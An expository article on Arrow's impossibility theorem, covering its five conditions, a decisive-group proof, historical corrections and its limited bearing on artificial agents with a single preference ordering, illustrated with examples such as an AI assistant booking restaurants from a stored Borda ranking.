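# Arrow's impossibility theorem and what it does and does not imply for rational choice by artificial agents

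## What Arrow's theorem says

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences or judgments into a collective decision. It concerns rules that combine several people's rankings of the same options into one overall ranking. When there are three or more options, no such rule can satisfy five conditions that each look modest on their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow found the result as a graduate student, published it in 1950 and shared the 1972 Nobel prize in economics. He had voting and economic policy in mind, but the mathematics does not require the rankings to belong to people. Writers have since applied the theorem to single agents that weigh several goals, and to AI models trained on the preferences of many users. Whether those applications succeed depends on exactly what the conditions require.

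### Three voters and a majority cycle

Suppose three voters rank the options A, B and C from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them ABC, voter 2 ranks them BCA and voter 3 ranks them CAB. They vote on the options two at a time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A, even though A beats B and B beats C. This pattern is called a majority cycle.

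No option is best in a cycle, because each one loses to another. The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the group first compares A with B and puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with A and C, B wins. Each of the three voters, however, has a clear favourite.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published this paradox in 1785. According to Suzumura's *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare* (2002), Condorcet's first long illustration used three propositions about whether restrictions on commerce can be just. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow used the same three rankings with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the options. He also cited a then-recent case in the United States Congress, where the options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public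 schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda examined particular voting methods one at a time, as did most of their successors. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that an acceptable method should meet and asked which of all possible methods meet them.

### Orderings, profiles and aggregation rules

Let X be the set of options, and number the individuals from 1 to n. The expression x Rᵢ y means that individual i ranks x at least as high as y. Arrow assumed that each person's ranking is complete, so that for any two options x and y, either x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x (or both). He also assumed that it is transitive, so that if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z. A ranking with both properties is a preference ordering. If x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ x both hold, individual i is indifferent between x and y. If only x Rᵢ y holds, individual i strictly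 prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y.

A profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of preference orderings, one for each individual. For example, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB form a profile for three individuals. An aggregation rule, f, is a function that assigns an overall ranking or choice to every profile it accepts. In Arrow's theorem the output is a ranking, written R without a subscript, and P denotes strict preference within that ranking. Arrow used the name "social welfare function" only for rules whose output is always an ordering. Modern presentations, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), list that requirement as a separate condition, so that one can ask what happens without it.

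The options and the individuals are fixed, but the preferences vary. Someone has to choose the aggregation rule before learning what the individuals prefer, so the rule is like a lookup table that gives an overall ranking for every possible preference profile.

### The five conditions and the theorem

In the table below, f assigns the overall ranking R to the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and R′ to a second profile (R₁′, …, Rₙ′).

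| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | The rule accepts every possible profile. | f is defined for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of orderings of X. |
| Social Ordering | The output is always a complete and transitive ranking. | For every profile that f accepts, R is an ordering of X. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the output ranks x above y. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
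| Nondictatorship | No one individual's strict preferences always become the overall ones. | There is no i such that, for every profile and all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y. |
| Arrow's independence | The overall ranking of x and y depends on individual rankings of x and y only. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y. |

The last condition is usually called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Several different conditions go by that name, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

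Unrestricted Domain requires a rule to cover many cases, even with only three people and three options. Three options can be ordered in 13 ways: six without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last place, and one in which all three tie. Three people can combine these orderings in 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 ways, and the rule must give a result for each of these profiles. The number of possible rules is far larger. Suzumura counts them for the smallest interesting case, with two people, three options and no ties. There are 36 profiles and six possible outputs for each, which makes 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸. That is too many to inspect one by one, which is why Arrow's method of starting from conditions was such an advance.

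Arrow's theorem states: if X contains at least three options and the number of individuals is finite, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions.

Arrow's theorem holds only when there are at least three options. With two options a cycle cannot arise, and majority voting among two or more people meets all of Arrow's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that accepts all combinations of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when a voter changes sides.

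The theorem implies only that each rule must violate at least one condition, either at a single profile or in how its results for different profiles relate to each other. Some profiles cause no problem. For example, if all three voters rank the options ABC, majority voting also ranks them ABC.

Taken alone, even the cyclic profile has acceptable overall rankings. A three-way tie between A, B and C, for example, is complete and transitive, and it overrides no unanimous preference. The difficulty is that the rule must also cover other profiles. Under Arrow's independence, a tie between A and B here forces a tie between them in every other profile where voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B and voter 2 prefers B to A, wherever C stands. The economist Ian Little objected to this in 1952, arguing that if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and no reason to expect the new order to resemble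 the old one in any particular way. Suzumura similarly holds that the theorem rules out a reasonable process for attaching a ranking to each profile, but leaves open whether a good ranking exists for the profile that people actually have. Later theorems do reach an impossibility within a single profile, but they replace Arrow's independence with a different and more contestable condition.

### How familiar rules fail

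Pairwise majority voting ranks x at least as high as y if at least as many people strictly prefer x to y as strictly prefer y to x. It accepts every profile. When all n people strictly prefer x to y, the count is n to zero, so the rule satisfies Weak Pareto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* verify. The count for x and y doesn't depend on how anyone ranks other options, so the rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition. With three or more voters, there is no dictator, because the others can outvote any one person. The rule fails Social Ordering, because the profile ABC, BCA, CAB produces a cycle.

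Economists have disagreed about whether that failure is serious. In 1950 Arrow defended the requirement of an ordering by analogy with a rational consumer, who ranks all the options once and then takes the highest one available on each occasion. James Buchanan replied in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups without justification. In the second edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason, that an overall ordering makes the final choice independent of the path by which the group reaches it. Without one, the choice can depend on the path, as the three agendas above show.

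A second rule copies one person's ranking. It always returns an ordering, respects unanimity (the person copied is part of any unanimous group) and needs only the rankings of x and y to rank x and y. It fails Nondictatorship. A dictator in Arrow's technical sense need not have any power, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theorem describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member is a complete conformist who adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. He and his neighbour always form a majority, so his strict preferences always become the committee's. He therefore fits Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he influences nothing. The example works only if profiles in which he disagrees with both colleagues can never occur. Unrestricted Domain includes such profiles, and in them he loses the vote.

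A rule could also ignore everyone's preferences and always return the ranking ABC, as a strict religious code might. Such a rule satisfies every condition except Weak Pareto, which it violates when everyone prefers B to A.

The Borda count is a more serious candidate. Borda proposed it to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and the Academy used it to elect members until 1800, when, according to Suzumura, Napoleon Bonaparte, then a new member, attacked it. Each option receives points for its position in each person's ranking, and the totals determine the overall ranking. With four options, for example, first place can earn four points, second place three, third place two and last place one. The totals always produce an ordering, and an option that everyone prefers to another always has the higher total. No voter is a dictator. But the rule violates Arrow's independence condition, as the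 following example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ABCD | BACD | BACD | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 |
| After | ACDB | BACD | BACD | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

B beats A by 11 points to 10 in the first profile. When voter 1 moves B from second place to last, A beats B by 10 to 9. Voter 1 still prefers A to B, and voters 2 and 3 still prefer B to A. Only voter 1's ranking of B against C and D has changed, and under Arrow's independence condition, that must not affect the rule's ranking of A and B.

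The same example shows how a voter can cheat. Voter 1 may really rank B second but report it as last to get A elected. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly answered that his method was meant for honest people.

Arrow's own illustration of independence is less apt. He imagined that a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings, and he argued that the result should be the same as if the dead candidate's name had never been on the lists. In his example, which uses the same points, two voters have the ranking xyzw and one has zwxy, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y drops out and the remaining candidates receive three, two and one points, x and z tie at seven each. But here the set of candidates shrinks while the preference profile stays the same, whereas Arrow's independence compares two different profiles over the same options. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973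 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later took the opposite view. Only the condition on profiles appears in the theorem, so anyone applying it needs to check which of the two properties a given rule or agent violates.

Arrow's independence condition limits which preferences may affect the ranking of x and y, but the rule may still use other facts about x and y. For instance, a rule could favour a transfer of money from rich to poor and oppose the reverse transfer, even if the pattern of individual preferences is the same in both cases.

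### Why the inputs are only rankings

A profile records which options each person prefers but not how strongly, so it contains ordinal information but no cardinal information. Arrow left out the strength of preferences deliberately because he held that the "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", where a utility is a number for how good an option is for someone.

Suppose Ann's utilities are 3 for option A and 0 for option B, while Bob's are 0 for A and 2 for B. The sum favours A by 3 to 2. If Bob's utility is instead measured in units half as large, his numbers become 0 and 4, and the sum favours B, although neither person's preferences have changed. Unless something fixes how Bob's units relate to Ann's, the total depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Arrow concluded that a rule could not use such numbers meaningfully and needed only rankings.

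Arthur Pigou and other economists in the utilitarian tradition had judged policies by total utility, which requires adding one person's utility to another's. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of utility between people have no objective validity, and by the end of that decade, Suzumura writes, economists widely accepted that they needed new foundations built on rankings alone. Arrow therefore worked with the kind of information his colleagues considered respectable. His 1950 paper restates the theorem with the exclusion of interpersonal comparisons as an explicit premise. The theorem as it stands does not cover rules that take comparable scores or grades as inputs.

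Arrow described his five conditions as "value judgments" that "could be called into question", and said that together they express the ideas of citizens' sovereignty and rationality in a general form. Mathematicians often call them axioms, which may make them sound like obvious truths. The proof shows that the conditions conflict, but it cannot show that a particular voting system, agent or training procedure ought to meet all of them.

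### From the 1950 paper to the modern statement

The conditions in Arrow's 1950 paper differ from the five in the table. In place of Weak Pareto, the paper required that an option not fall in the overall ranking because it rose in people's rankings. It also required that no comparison between two options be settled in advance, whatever people prefer. From these two conditions and independence, Arrow derived the principle that unanimous preferences prevail. His domain condition was also looser, requiring the rule to accept only a sufficiently wide range of "admissible" profiles. Arrow developed the argument at length in his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

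The loose domain condition was a mistake. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that the theorem, as Arrow had stated it, was "false in general". Eichinger (2009) reconstructs the counterexample in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*, a set of seminar slides about the original paper. There are four options, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of whom Blau called Glutton. Everyone can rank a, b and c in any way, but must put d either above or below all three. If Glutton puts d first, everyone else puts it last, and vice versa. The rule follows Glutton on a, b and c and the others on the position of d, so it always produces an ordering. Glutton decides the ranking of a, b and c but does not count as a dictator, because the others always prevail on d.

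Blau restored the impossibility by requiring the rule to work under more disagreement. Opinions differed on how serious his criticism was. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism but argued that the essence of Arrow's argument survived it. Arrow restated the conditions in the second edition of his book in 1963, and the versions used today are based on that restatement. Under Unrestricted Domain, Blau's example no longer works, because people may place d between the other options. If Glutton prefers b to a while everyone else ranks a above d and d above b, the rule puts a above d, d above b and b above a, which is a cycle.

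### Checking a case against the theorem

The definitions suggest first checking whether an artificial agent or training procedure involves more than one preference ordering. An agent that already has a single complete and transitive ranking of its options does not need an aggregation rule to produce one. If there are several orderings, the next step is to check whether they resemble the voters' rankings in the theorem, which can occur in any combination and supply only ordinal information. If they do, the five conditions cannot all hold, and someone has to decide which of them the application can do without.

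## Why the five conditions cannot hold together

The standard proof of Arrow's theorem tracks the groups of individuals who can decide how the output ranks two options. It assumes that a rule meets every condition except Nondictatorship and shows that one individual must be a dictator. Arrow used this approach in 1963, as did the economist Amartya Sen in 1970, and the textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* follows them both. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (Abramsky 2014) gives a compact version that, like the one below, allows ties.

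### Decisive groups

A group G is decisive over x against y if the output ranks x above y in every profile where all members of G strictly prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. ("Above" means strictly above throughout.) For example, under majority voting with three voters, any two voters are decisive over every pair of options. Weak Pareto is the condition that the whole population is decisive over every pair. A dictator is a single person who is decisive over every pair.

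The proof also needs a weaker idea than decisiveness. Suppose that in some profile all members of G strictly prefer x to y, everyone else strictly prefers y to x, and the output ranks x above y. Then G has won x over y against the rest. Under Arrow's independence, G wins again in every profile where people split the same way over x and y. But this does not make G decisive, because it leaves open what happens when some outsiders are indifferent or side with G. A perverse rule might even rank y above x once some outsiders switched to preferring x.

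### Step 1: one win makes a group decisive over every pair

Suppose G has won x over y against the rest, and let z be any third option. The first aim is to show that G is decisive over x against z. Take any profile in which all members of G strictly prefer x to z, and call it the target. Outsiders may rank x and z in any way. Now construct a second profile, with any further options placed below these three:

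| Individuals | Ranking in the constructed profile |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x, then y, then z |
| Everyone else | y first, then x and z as in the target |

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule accepts the constructed profile. | Unrestricted Domain |
| 2 | Its output there ranks x above y. | Independence: people split over x and y as they did when G won. |
| 3 | It ranks y above z. | Weak Pareto: everyone prefers y to z. |
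| 4 | It therefore ranks x above z. | Transitivity |
| 5 | The output for the target also ranks x above z. | Independence: each person ranks x and z the same way in both profiles. |

The target could be any profile in which G's members prefer x to z, so G is decisive over x against z.

A similar argument replaces the first option, x, with z. The target can be any profile in which all members of G strictly prefer z to y. In the constructed profile, members of G rank z first, then x, then y, and everyone else ranks y and z as in the target, with x below both. Everyone prefers z to x, so the output ranks z above x. It also ranks x above y, because G already prevails on that pair. By transitivity, it ranks z above y. Each person ranks y and z the same way in both profiles, so by independence the output for the target also ranks z above y.

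A group that is decisive over a pair also wins that pair when everyone else opposes it, so these replacements can continue. If xy stands for "x against y", they lead from xy to xz, yz, yx, zx, zy and back to xy. This covers all six ordered pairs, and the last replacement shows that the group is fully decisive over xy, where at first we knew only that it wins when everyone else is opposed. The same replacements bring in any further options one at a time. Some textbooks call this spread of power contagion.

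### Step 2: a decisive group contains a smaller one

Let G be a decisive group with at least two members, and divide it into two parts with at least one person in each. Consider the following profile, which uses the three rankings from the majority cycle:

| Individuals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of G | ABC |
| Second part of G | CAB |
| Everyone else | BCA |

All members of G prefer A to B, so the output ranks A above B. Because the output is complete, it either ranks C above B or ranks B at least as high as C.

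- If it ranks C above B, the second part of G has won against the rest, since everyone outside that part prefers B to C. By Step 1, the second part is decisive over every pair.
- If it ranks B at least as high as C, it must rank A above C. Otherwise C would be at least as high as A, and transitivity would make B at least as high as A. Only the first part of G prefers A to C, so the first part has won against the rest and is decisive over every pair.

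Which part ends up decisive depends on the rule, but one of them always does.

### Step 3: shrink the group to one person

By Weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive over every pair. By Step 2, any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. In a population of n people, applying Step 2 repeatedly therefore leads to a decisive group of one after at most n − 1 applications. That person is a dictator, which Nondictatorship forbids, so no rule meets all five conditions.

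Splitting each group as evenly as possible narrows a population of one million to a single person in at most 20 steps.

### What each condition contributes

The next table lists where the proof breaks when a condition is missing, with a rule that meets all the other requirements.

| Missing condition | Where the proof breaks | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | Steps 1 and 2 may call for a profile that the rule does not accept. | Blau's rule for Glutton and the others |
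| Social Ordering: transitivity | In line 4 of Step 1 and the second case of Step 2, power over one pair no longer gives power over another. | Pairwise majority voting |
| Social Ordering: completeness | In Step 2, the output may leave B and C unranked, so neither part wins. | Rank x above y only when everyone does, and leave other pairs unranked |
| Weak Pareto | Line 3 of Step 1 fails, and Step 3 has no decisive group to start from. | Always return ABC |
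| Arrow's independence | In lines 2 and 5 of Step 1, a result at one profile no longer settles any other. | Borda count |
| Nondictatorship | Every step works, but the dictator at the end contradicts nothing. | Copy one person's ranking |

The three-voter majority cycle shows how the proof uses transitivity. Voters 1 and 3, who rank the options ABC and CAB, form a decisive group, so A beats B. B also beats C, so the second case of Step 2 applies. A transitive ranking would then have to put A above C, which would make voter 1 a dictator. Majority voting instead puts C above A, so the result is a cycle and voter 1 does not become a dictator.

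The Borda count blocks the proof at a different point, line 2 of Step 1. In the earlier example with four options, voter 1 prefers A to B and the other two voters prefer B to A. A finishes above B if voter 1 ranks B last, but below B if voter 1 ranks B second. Winning the comparison under one set of rankings therefore does not guarantee that voter 1 wins it under another.

The proof doesn't need all of Unrestricted Domain. Each constructed profile concerns only three options, so it is enough that people can rank any three options in every combination, which is how Abramsky states the condition. Blau's example narrowly fails this condition. People can rank a, b and c freely, so the proof applies to those three and shows that Glutton is decisive over them. To extend Glutton's power to d, Step 1 needs a profile in which Glutton ranks a, b and d in that order while everyone else puts b above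 d. Blau's domain excludes that profile, so Glutton's power does not extend to d.

Independence alone excludes almost every rule in the case that Suzumura counted, with two people, three options and no ties. Tang and Lin (2009) examined this case in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*. Of its roughly 10²⁸ rules, only 94 satisfy independence. Two are dictatorships, which copy one person's ranking, two reverse one person's ranking, and six always return the same ranking. Each of the other 84 switches between two rankings that differ in the order of one pair. Weak Pareto then eliminates all but the two dictatorships.

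Tang and Lin infer that independence is the main source of the conflict. But they counted only rules whose output is always an ordering, so the figure of 94 reflects Social Ordering as well. Two people can rank a pair in four ways between them, and a rule that treats each pair separately can rank the pair either way in each case, which makes 2⁴ = 16 ways to handle one pair. Three pairs give 16³ = 4,096 combinations, of which only 94 always produce a transitive output.

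The mathematician Donald Saari explains this clash in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Arrow impossibility theorem*. A rule that satisfies independence handles each pair of options separately, so it cannot use the fact that each voter's own ranking is transitive. In a group of three irrational voters, two might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while the third has the opposite preference on every pair. Majority voting then produces a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each by two to one. It produces the same result for three rational voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The cycle is a fair summary of what the irrational voters want, but the rational voters get it too, because the rule ignores how each voter's preferences on different pairs fit together, which is what distinguishes the two groups.

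### Three options and finitely many individuals

Step 1 needs a third option to extend a group's power from one pair of options to others, since two options form only one pair. Step 2 needs three options to form the cycle.

The proof relies on the number of individuals being finite only in Step 3. If the individuals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, a decisive group can keep shrinking without ever reaching a single person. For example, the group might contain everyone from number 2 onwards, then everyone from number 3 onwards, and so on, and nobody belongs to all of these groups.

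Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that some rules for infinite populations meet all of Arrow's conditions. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, described the structure of such rules. The decisive groups always form an ultrafilter, which Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, explains as a way of dividing sets into large and not large. The whole population is large, the overlap of two large groups is large, and a group is large exactly when the group of everyone outside it is not.

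The rule built from an ultrafilter ranks x at least as high as y whenever a large group does. Its ranking is transitive, because if one large group ranks x at least as high as y and another ranks y at least as high as z, then everyone in their overlap ranks x at least as high as z, and the overlap is large. In a finite population, every ultrafilter consists of all the groups that contain one particular person, so that person is a dictator. An infinite population also has ultrafilters in which no group of one person is large.

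This exception has little practical use. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) notes that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove that these ultrafilters exist without the axiom of choice or something like it. Eastaugh also describes a result by H. Reiju Mihara about an infinite society in which the recognised groups are those that a computer program can list and check. A nondictatorial rule for that society could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. Mihara's later paper, *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives a concrete rule, but calculating it requires an "oracle" that supplies the uncomputable answers.

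Even where such rules exist, power remains concentrated. If someone divides an infinite population into 100 equal blocks, or a million, repeated use of Step 2 shows that one block is decisive on its own. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) proves a related result for rankings without ties and a finite set of options. Under unanimity and independence, the output at every profile matches somebody's ranking, and nobody with a different ranking can change it alone. In a finite population that ranking always belongs to the same person, but in an infinite one the person can vary from profile to profile.

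### Other proofs and computer checks

The proof by decisive groups ends with a dictator, but it is also possible to start with a nondictatorial rule and find the profile where it breaks. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, does this for rankings without ties. With three voters and three options there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ possible rules. Independence, Weak Pareto and some first consequences of transitivity leave only eight candidates:

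- three copy one voter;
- one follows the majority;
- one follows the minority unless the vote is unanimous; and
- three reverse one voter's preferences unless the vote is unanimous.

Each of the five nondictatorial candidates produces a cycle for some profile of rankings. The rule that reverses voter 1 does so when the three voters rank the options CBA, BCA and CAB. Voter 1 prefers B to A and C to B, and neither preference is unanimous, so the rule puts A above B and B above C. Everyone prefers C to A, so it also puts C above A. D'Antoni gives a procedure for finding such a profile with any larger number of voters. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the argument to rankings with ties. They also show that at some profile the cycle includes every option. That is worse than a cycle among only three options, which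 could still leave a fourth above all the others.

Tang and Lin used a computer for part of their proof. They first showed by hand that if any rule met all the conditions, some rule for two people and three options would meet them too. To remove an option, they placed it last in everyone's ranking and looked at how the rule ordered the others. To remove a person, they made two people always agree. They proved that the option or pair can be chosen so that the smaller rule still meets all the conditions. A program then built up rules for the smallest case, abandoning each attempt as soon as it broke unanimity or independence. In less than a second it found that only two rules satisfy both, and each makes a different person the dictator. As a second check, they translated the conditions into 106,354 logical clauses, and a standard solver confirmed that the clauses cannot all be satisfied.

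Other researchers have used computers to check complete proofs of the theorem line by line. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* cites Freek Wiedijk's 2007 verification in the proof checker Mizar and Tobias Nipkow's 2009 verification in Isabelle, another proof checker. The theorem's mathematics is therefore not in doubt, and any dispute about a particular application must be about whether the conditions fit the case.

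### Inputs that are not people

Arrow's theorem can apply to inputs other than people's preferences because its proof uses only a finite list of orderings and a rule that combines them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "a theorem is a theorem", whatever its symbols stand for. The orderings could come from criteria, tests or measuring instruments, provided that they can occur in every combination the proof needs.

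Grossi points out that each Formula One race acts as a voter by ranking the drivers, and that the championship uses points to combine these rankings. From 1961 to 1990 the first six places earned 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Suppose that in a three-race season driver A wins the first two races with driver B second, and B wins the third. If A comes second in the third race, A takes the title by 24 points to 21. If A comes seventh, B takes it by 21 to 18. A has beaten B in the same two races either way, so the points system violates Arrow's independence condition. A different system based only on finishing orders could satisfy independence, but it would have to give up another of the five conditions. In a season with a single race, the championship can simply copy the finishing order, which makes that race a dictator in Arrow's sense, but not an objectionable one.

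## Checking whether there is anything to aggregate: an agent with one preference ordering

An agent that already has one preference ordering has nothing to combine, so Arrow's theorem does not restrict how it can choose. Yet people sometimes cite the theorem as proof that even one individual cannot choose rationally. Kapeller and colleagues argued in 2012 that a consumer who compares products on several attributes faces the same problem as a society with several voters, and that rational consumer choice is therefore impossible. Markey-Towler (2013) rejected the equivalence in *The Impossibility of Rational Consumer Choice*. The 2012 argument does at least start from several rankings, one for each attribute. A cruder version skips this step and takes the theorem to show that nobody can rank three options consistently.

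Arrow's proof starts with consistent individuals, each of whom has a complete and transitive ranking of the options. It shows a conflict between conditions on the rule for combining their rankings. If consistent individual rankings were impossible, there would be no inputs for the rule.

The requirements on one individual are compatible, because the ranking ABC meets them. An agent that follows this ranking picks A whenever A is available, B when A is missing, and C only when neither is available. Whether a particular person or AI model has such a ranking is an empirical question that we can answer by looking at their choices.

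### The theorem with one individual

Arrow's theorem covers any finite number of individuals, including one. In that case a profile is just one ordering, R₁, and two of the five conditions become:

- **Weak Pareto:** for every profile and all x and y, x P₁ y implies x P y.
- **Nondictatorship:** it is not true that, for every profile and all x and y, x P₁ y implies x P y.

With only one person, the non-dictatorship condition is the denial of the unanimity condition. A unanimous preference is then that person's preference, and a rule that respects unanimity has to follow it. No rule can meet both conditions, and this follows from their definitions alone, without a majority cycle, the independence condition or a third option. The contradiction appears even with two options, where majority voting among two or more people meets all of Arrow's conditions. It therefore differs from Arrow's discovery,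 which was that five conditions conflict in larger groups although any four of them are compatible.

Nobody has a reason to want a lone agent to satisfy Nondictatorship, because the agent would sometimes have to act against its own ranking. In at least one case where a delivery robot strictly prefers route x to route y, for example, the rule that guides its choices would have to rank y at least as high as x.

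Without Nondictatorship, the other four conditions are easy to meet. The agent can use its own ranking as the output, so that R = R₁. It can also break ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, because Weak Pareto applies only to strict preferences. Either way, the agent is its own "dictator" only in the sense that its choices follow its preferences.

The single ordering may also belong to somebody else. If a travel assistant follows one customer's ranking of flights, the customer is the dictator in Arrow's sense. The theorem takes the list of individuals as given, so it doesn't address whether the assistant should also consider the rankings of the customer's family.

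An agent's one ordering may itself come from an earlier aggregation. Suppose a developer collects rankings from a thousand people, combines them and installs the result in an agent. Arrow's theorem may limit the rule the developer used, but it puts no further limit on an agent that follows the finished ranking.

### Four conditions with similar names

Much of the confusion about single agents comes from the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives". In a 2023 article on Econlib, an economics website, James Broughel took Arrow's condition to be about one person's preferences. His example was a student who prefers going to a party over studying, until he thinks about getting into a good college. Broughel concluded that Arrow's theorem overlooks long-term consequences. In the comments, Pierre Lemieux replied that the condition applies to the social welfare function, not to an individual's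 utility. David Henderson added that getting into college is a consequence of studying, so it is not a third option. Both replies are correct. Arrow let individuals rank options for any reason, including consequences years away.

At least four conditions go by this name or a similar one:

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | How individuals rank other options | The overall ranking of x and y |
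| Menu consistency | Other options disappear from the menu | An option that the agent picked before is still one it picks |
| Luce's condition | Other options join or leave the menu | How many times likelier the agent is to pick x than y |
| Independence axiom of expected utility | The outcome that two gambles have in common | Which gamble the agent prefers |

In an old joke, a waitress offers the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. She comes back to say that there is also cherry. "In that case," he says, "I'll have blueberry." This breaks menu consistency, because he picks blueberry from the menu of three but not from the menu of two. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) uses a similar case with apple pie, brownies and chocolate mousse. Each story has one customer, whose tastes do not change, so it involves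 only one profile and cannot violate Arrow's independence.

An agent that follows a single ordering is always menu consistent, because the best option on a menu is still the best after other options are removed. Conversely, *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) explains that if a menu-consistent agent picks exactly one option from every finite menu, some strict ranking accounts for all of its choices.

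If the agent may accept several options as equally good, menu consistency does not guarantee that a preference ordering fits its choices. Suppose it accepts either tea or coffee when these are the only drinks, but accepts only tea when juice is also available. These choices are menu-consistent because tea, the only drink accepted from the larger menu, is also accepted from the smaller one. But no ordering fits them, since tea and coffee would have to be tied on the smaller menu while tea ranked above coffee on the larger one.

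Suppose two menus both contain x and y, and an agent accepts x from the first and y from the second. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires it to accept x from the second as well. Arrow proved in 1959 that an agent satisfies this axiom exactly when it chooses according to a complete and transitive ranking. Some writers call this axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives" too, which Kretz and Puppe call "unfortunate".

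Breaking menu consistency isn't always irrational. Amartya Sen described a modest guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. The guest picks the medium piece when there is a large one, but picks the small piece when the medium one is the largest left. Brandt and Harrenstein answer that the description of each option needs to include the pieces left for others. Taking the medium piece and leaving a large one is then a different option from taking it and leaving only a small one, so the inconsistency disappears. Anyone who tests an artificial agent also has to decide what counts as the same option.

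In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition for agents whose choices are partly random. If an agent is twice as likely to pick A as B when those are the only options, it must stay twice as likely to pick A as B when other options are added. If no option has zero probability, the condition holds exactly when each option has a fixed weight and the agent picks options in proportion to their weights. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, the agent picks A two-thirds of the time from A and B, and half of the time from all three. Many reward models use the two-option version of this formula. Such an agent may pick apple pie today and blueberry tomorrow, so its individual choices can look like Morgenbesser's even though its probabilities obey Luce's condition.

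The condition gives poor predictions when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the others, and the bus company then adds blue buses that are identical except for colour. If the commuter is equally likely to take either colour of bus, Luce's condition implies that they now choose each of the three options a third of the time. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and takes each colour of bus a quarter of the time.

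Under the independence axiom of expected utility, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X. The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that break this axiom. In a common version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

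The two options in each pair differ only in what they pay in 11% of cases. One pays $1 million in all of those cases, while the other pays $5 million in ten-elevenths of them and nothing in the rest. In the remaining 89% of cases, both options in a pair pay the same amount, so under the independence axiom it shouldn't matter whether that amount is $1 million or nothing. A person with these preferences violates the axiom but can still put all four options in one complete and transitive ranking and always pick the highest one available, which makes their choices menu consistent.

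### A stored Borda ranking

An agent that serves a group can satisfy menu consistency while violating Arrow's independence. Kretz and Puppe give seven rankings for which this happens. Suppose the rankings belong to seven colleagues, and an AI assistant books one of three restaurants, A, B or C, for them. Two colleagues rank the restaurants ABC, two rank them CAB and three rank them BCA. The assistant calculates a Borda count once, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. B gets 15 points, C gets 14 and A gets 13. The assistant stores the ranking BCA and from then on books the highest-ranked restaurant that has a free table.

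A second assistant has the same information but calculates the points again each time, using only the restaurants with free tables. Their bookings differ on one menu:

| Restaurants available | Stored ranking | Points recalculated each time |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B | B |
| A and B | B | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | C | C |

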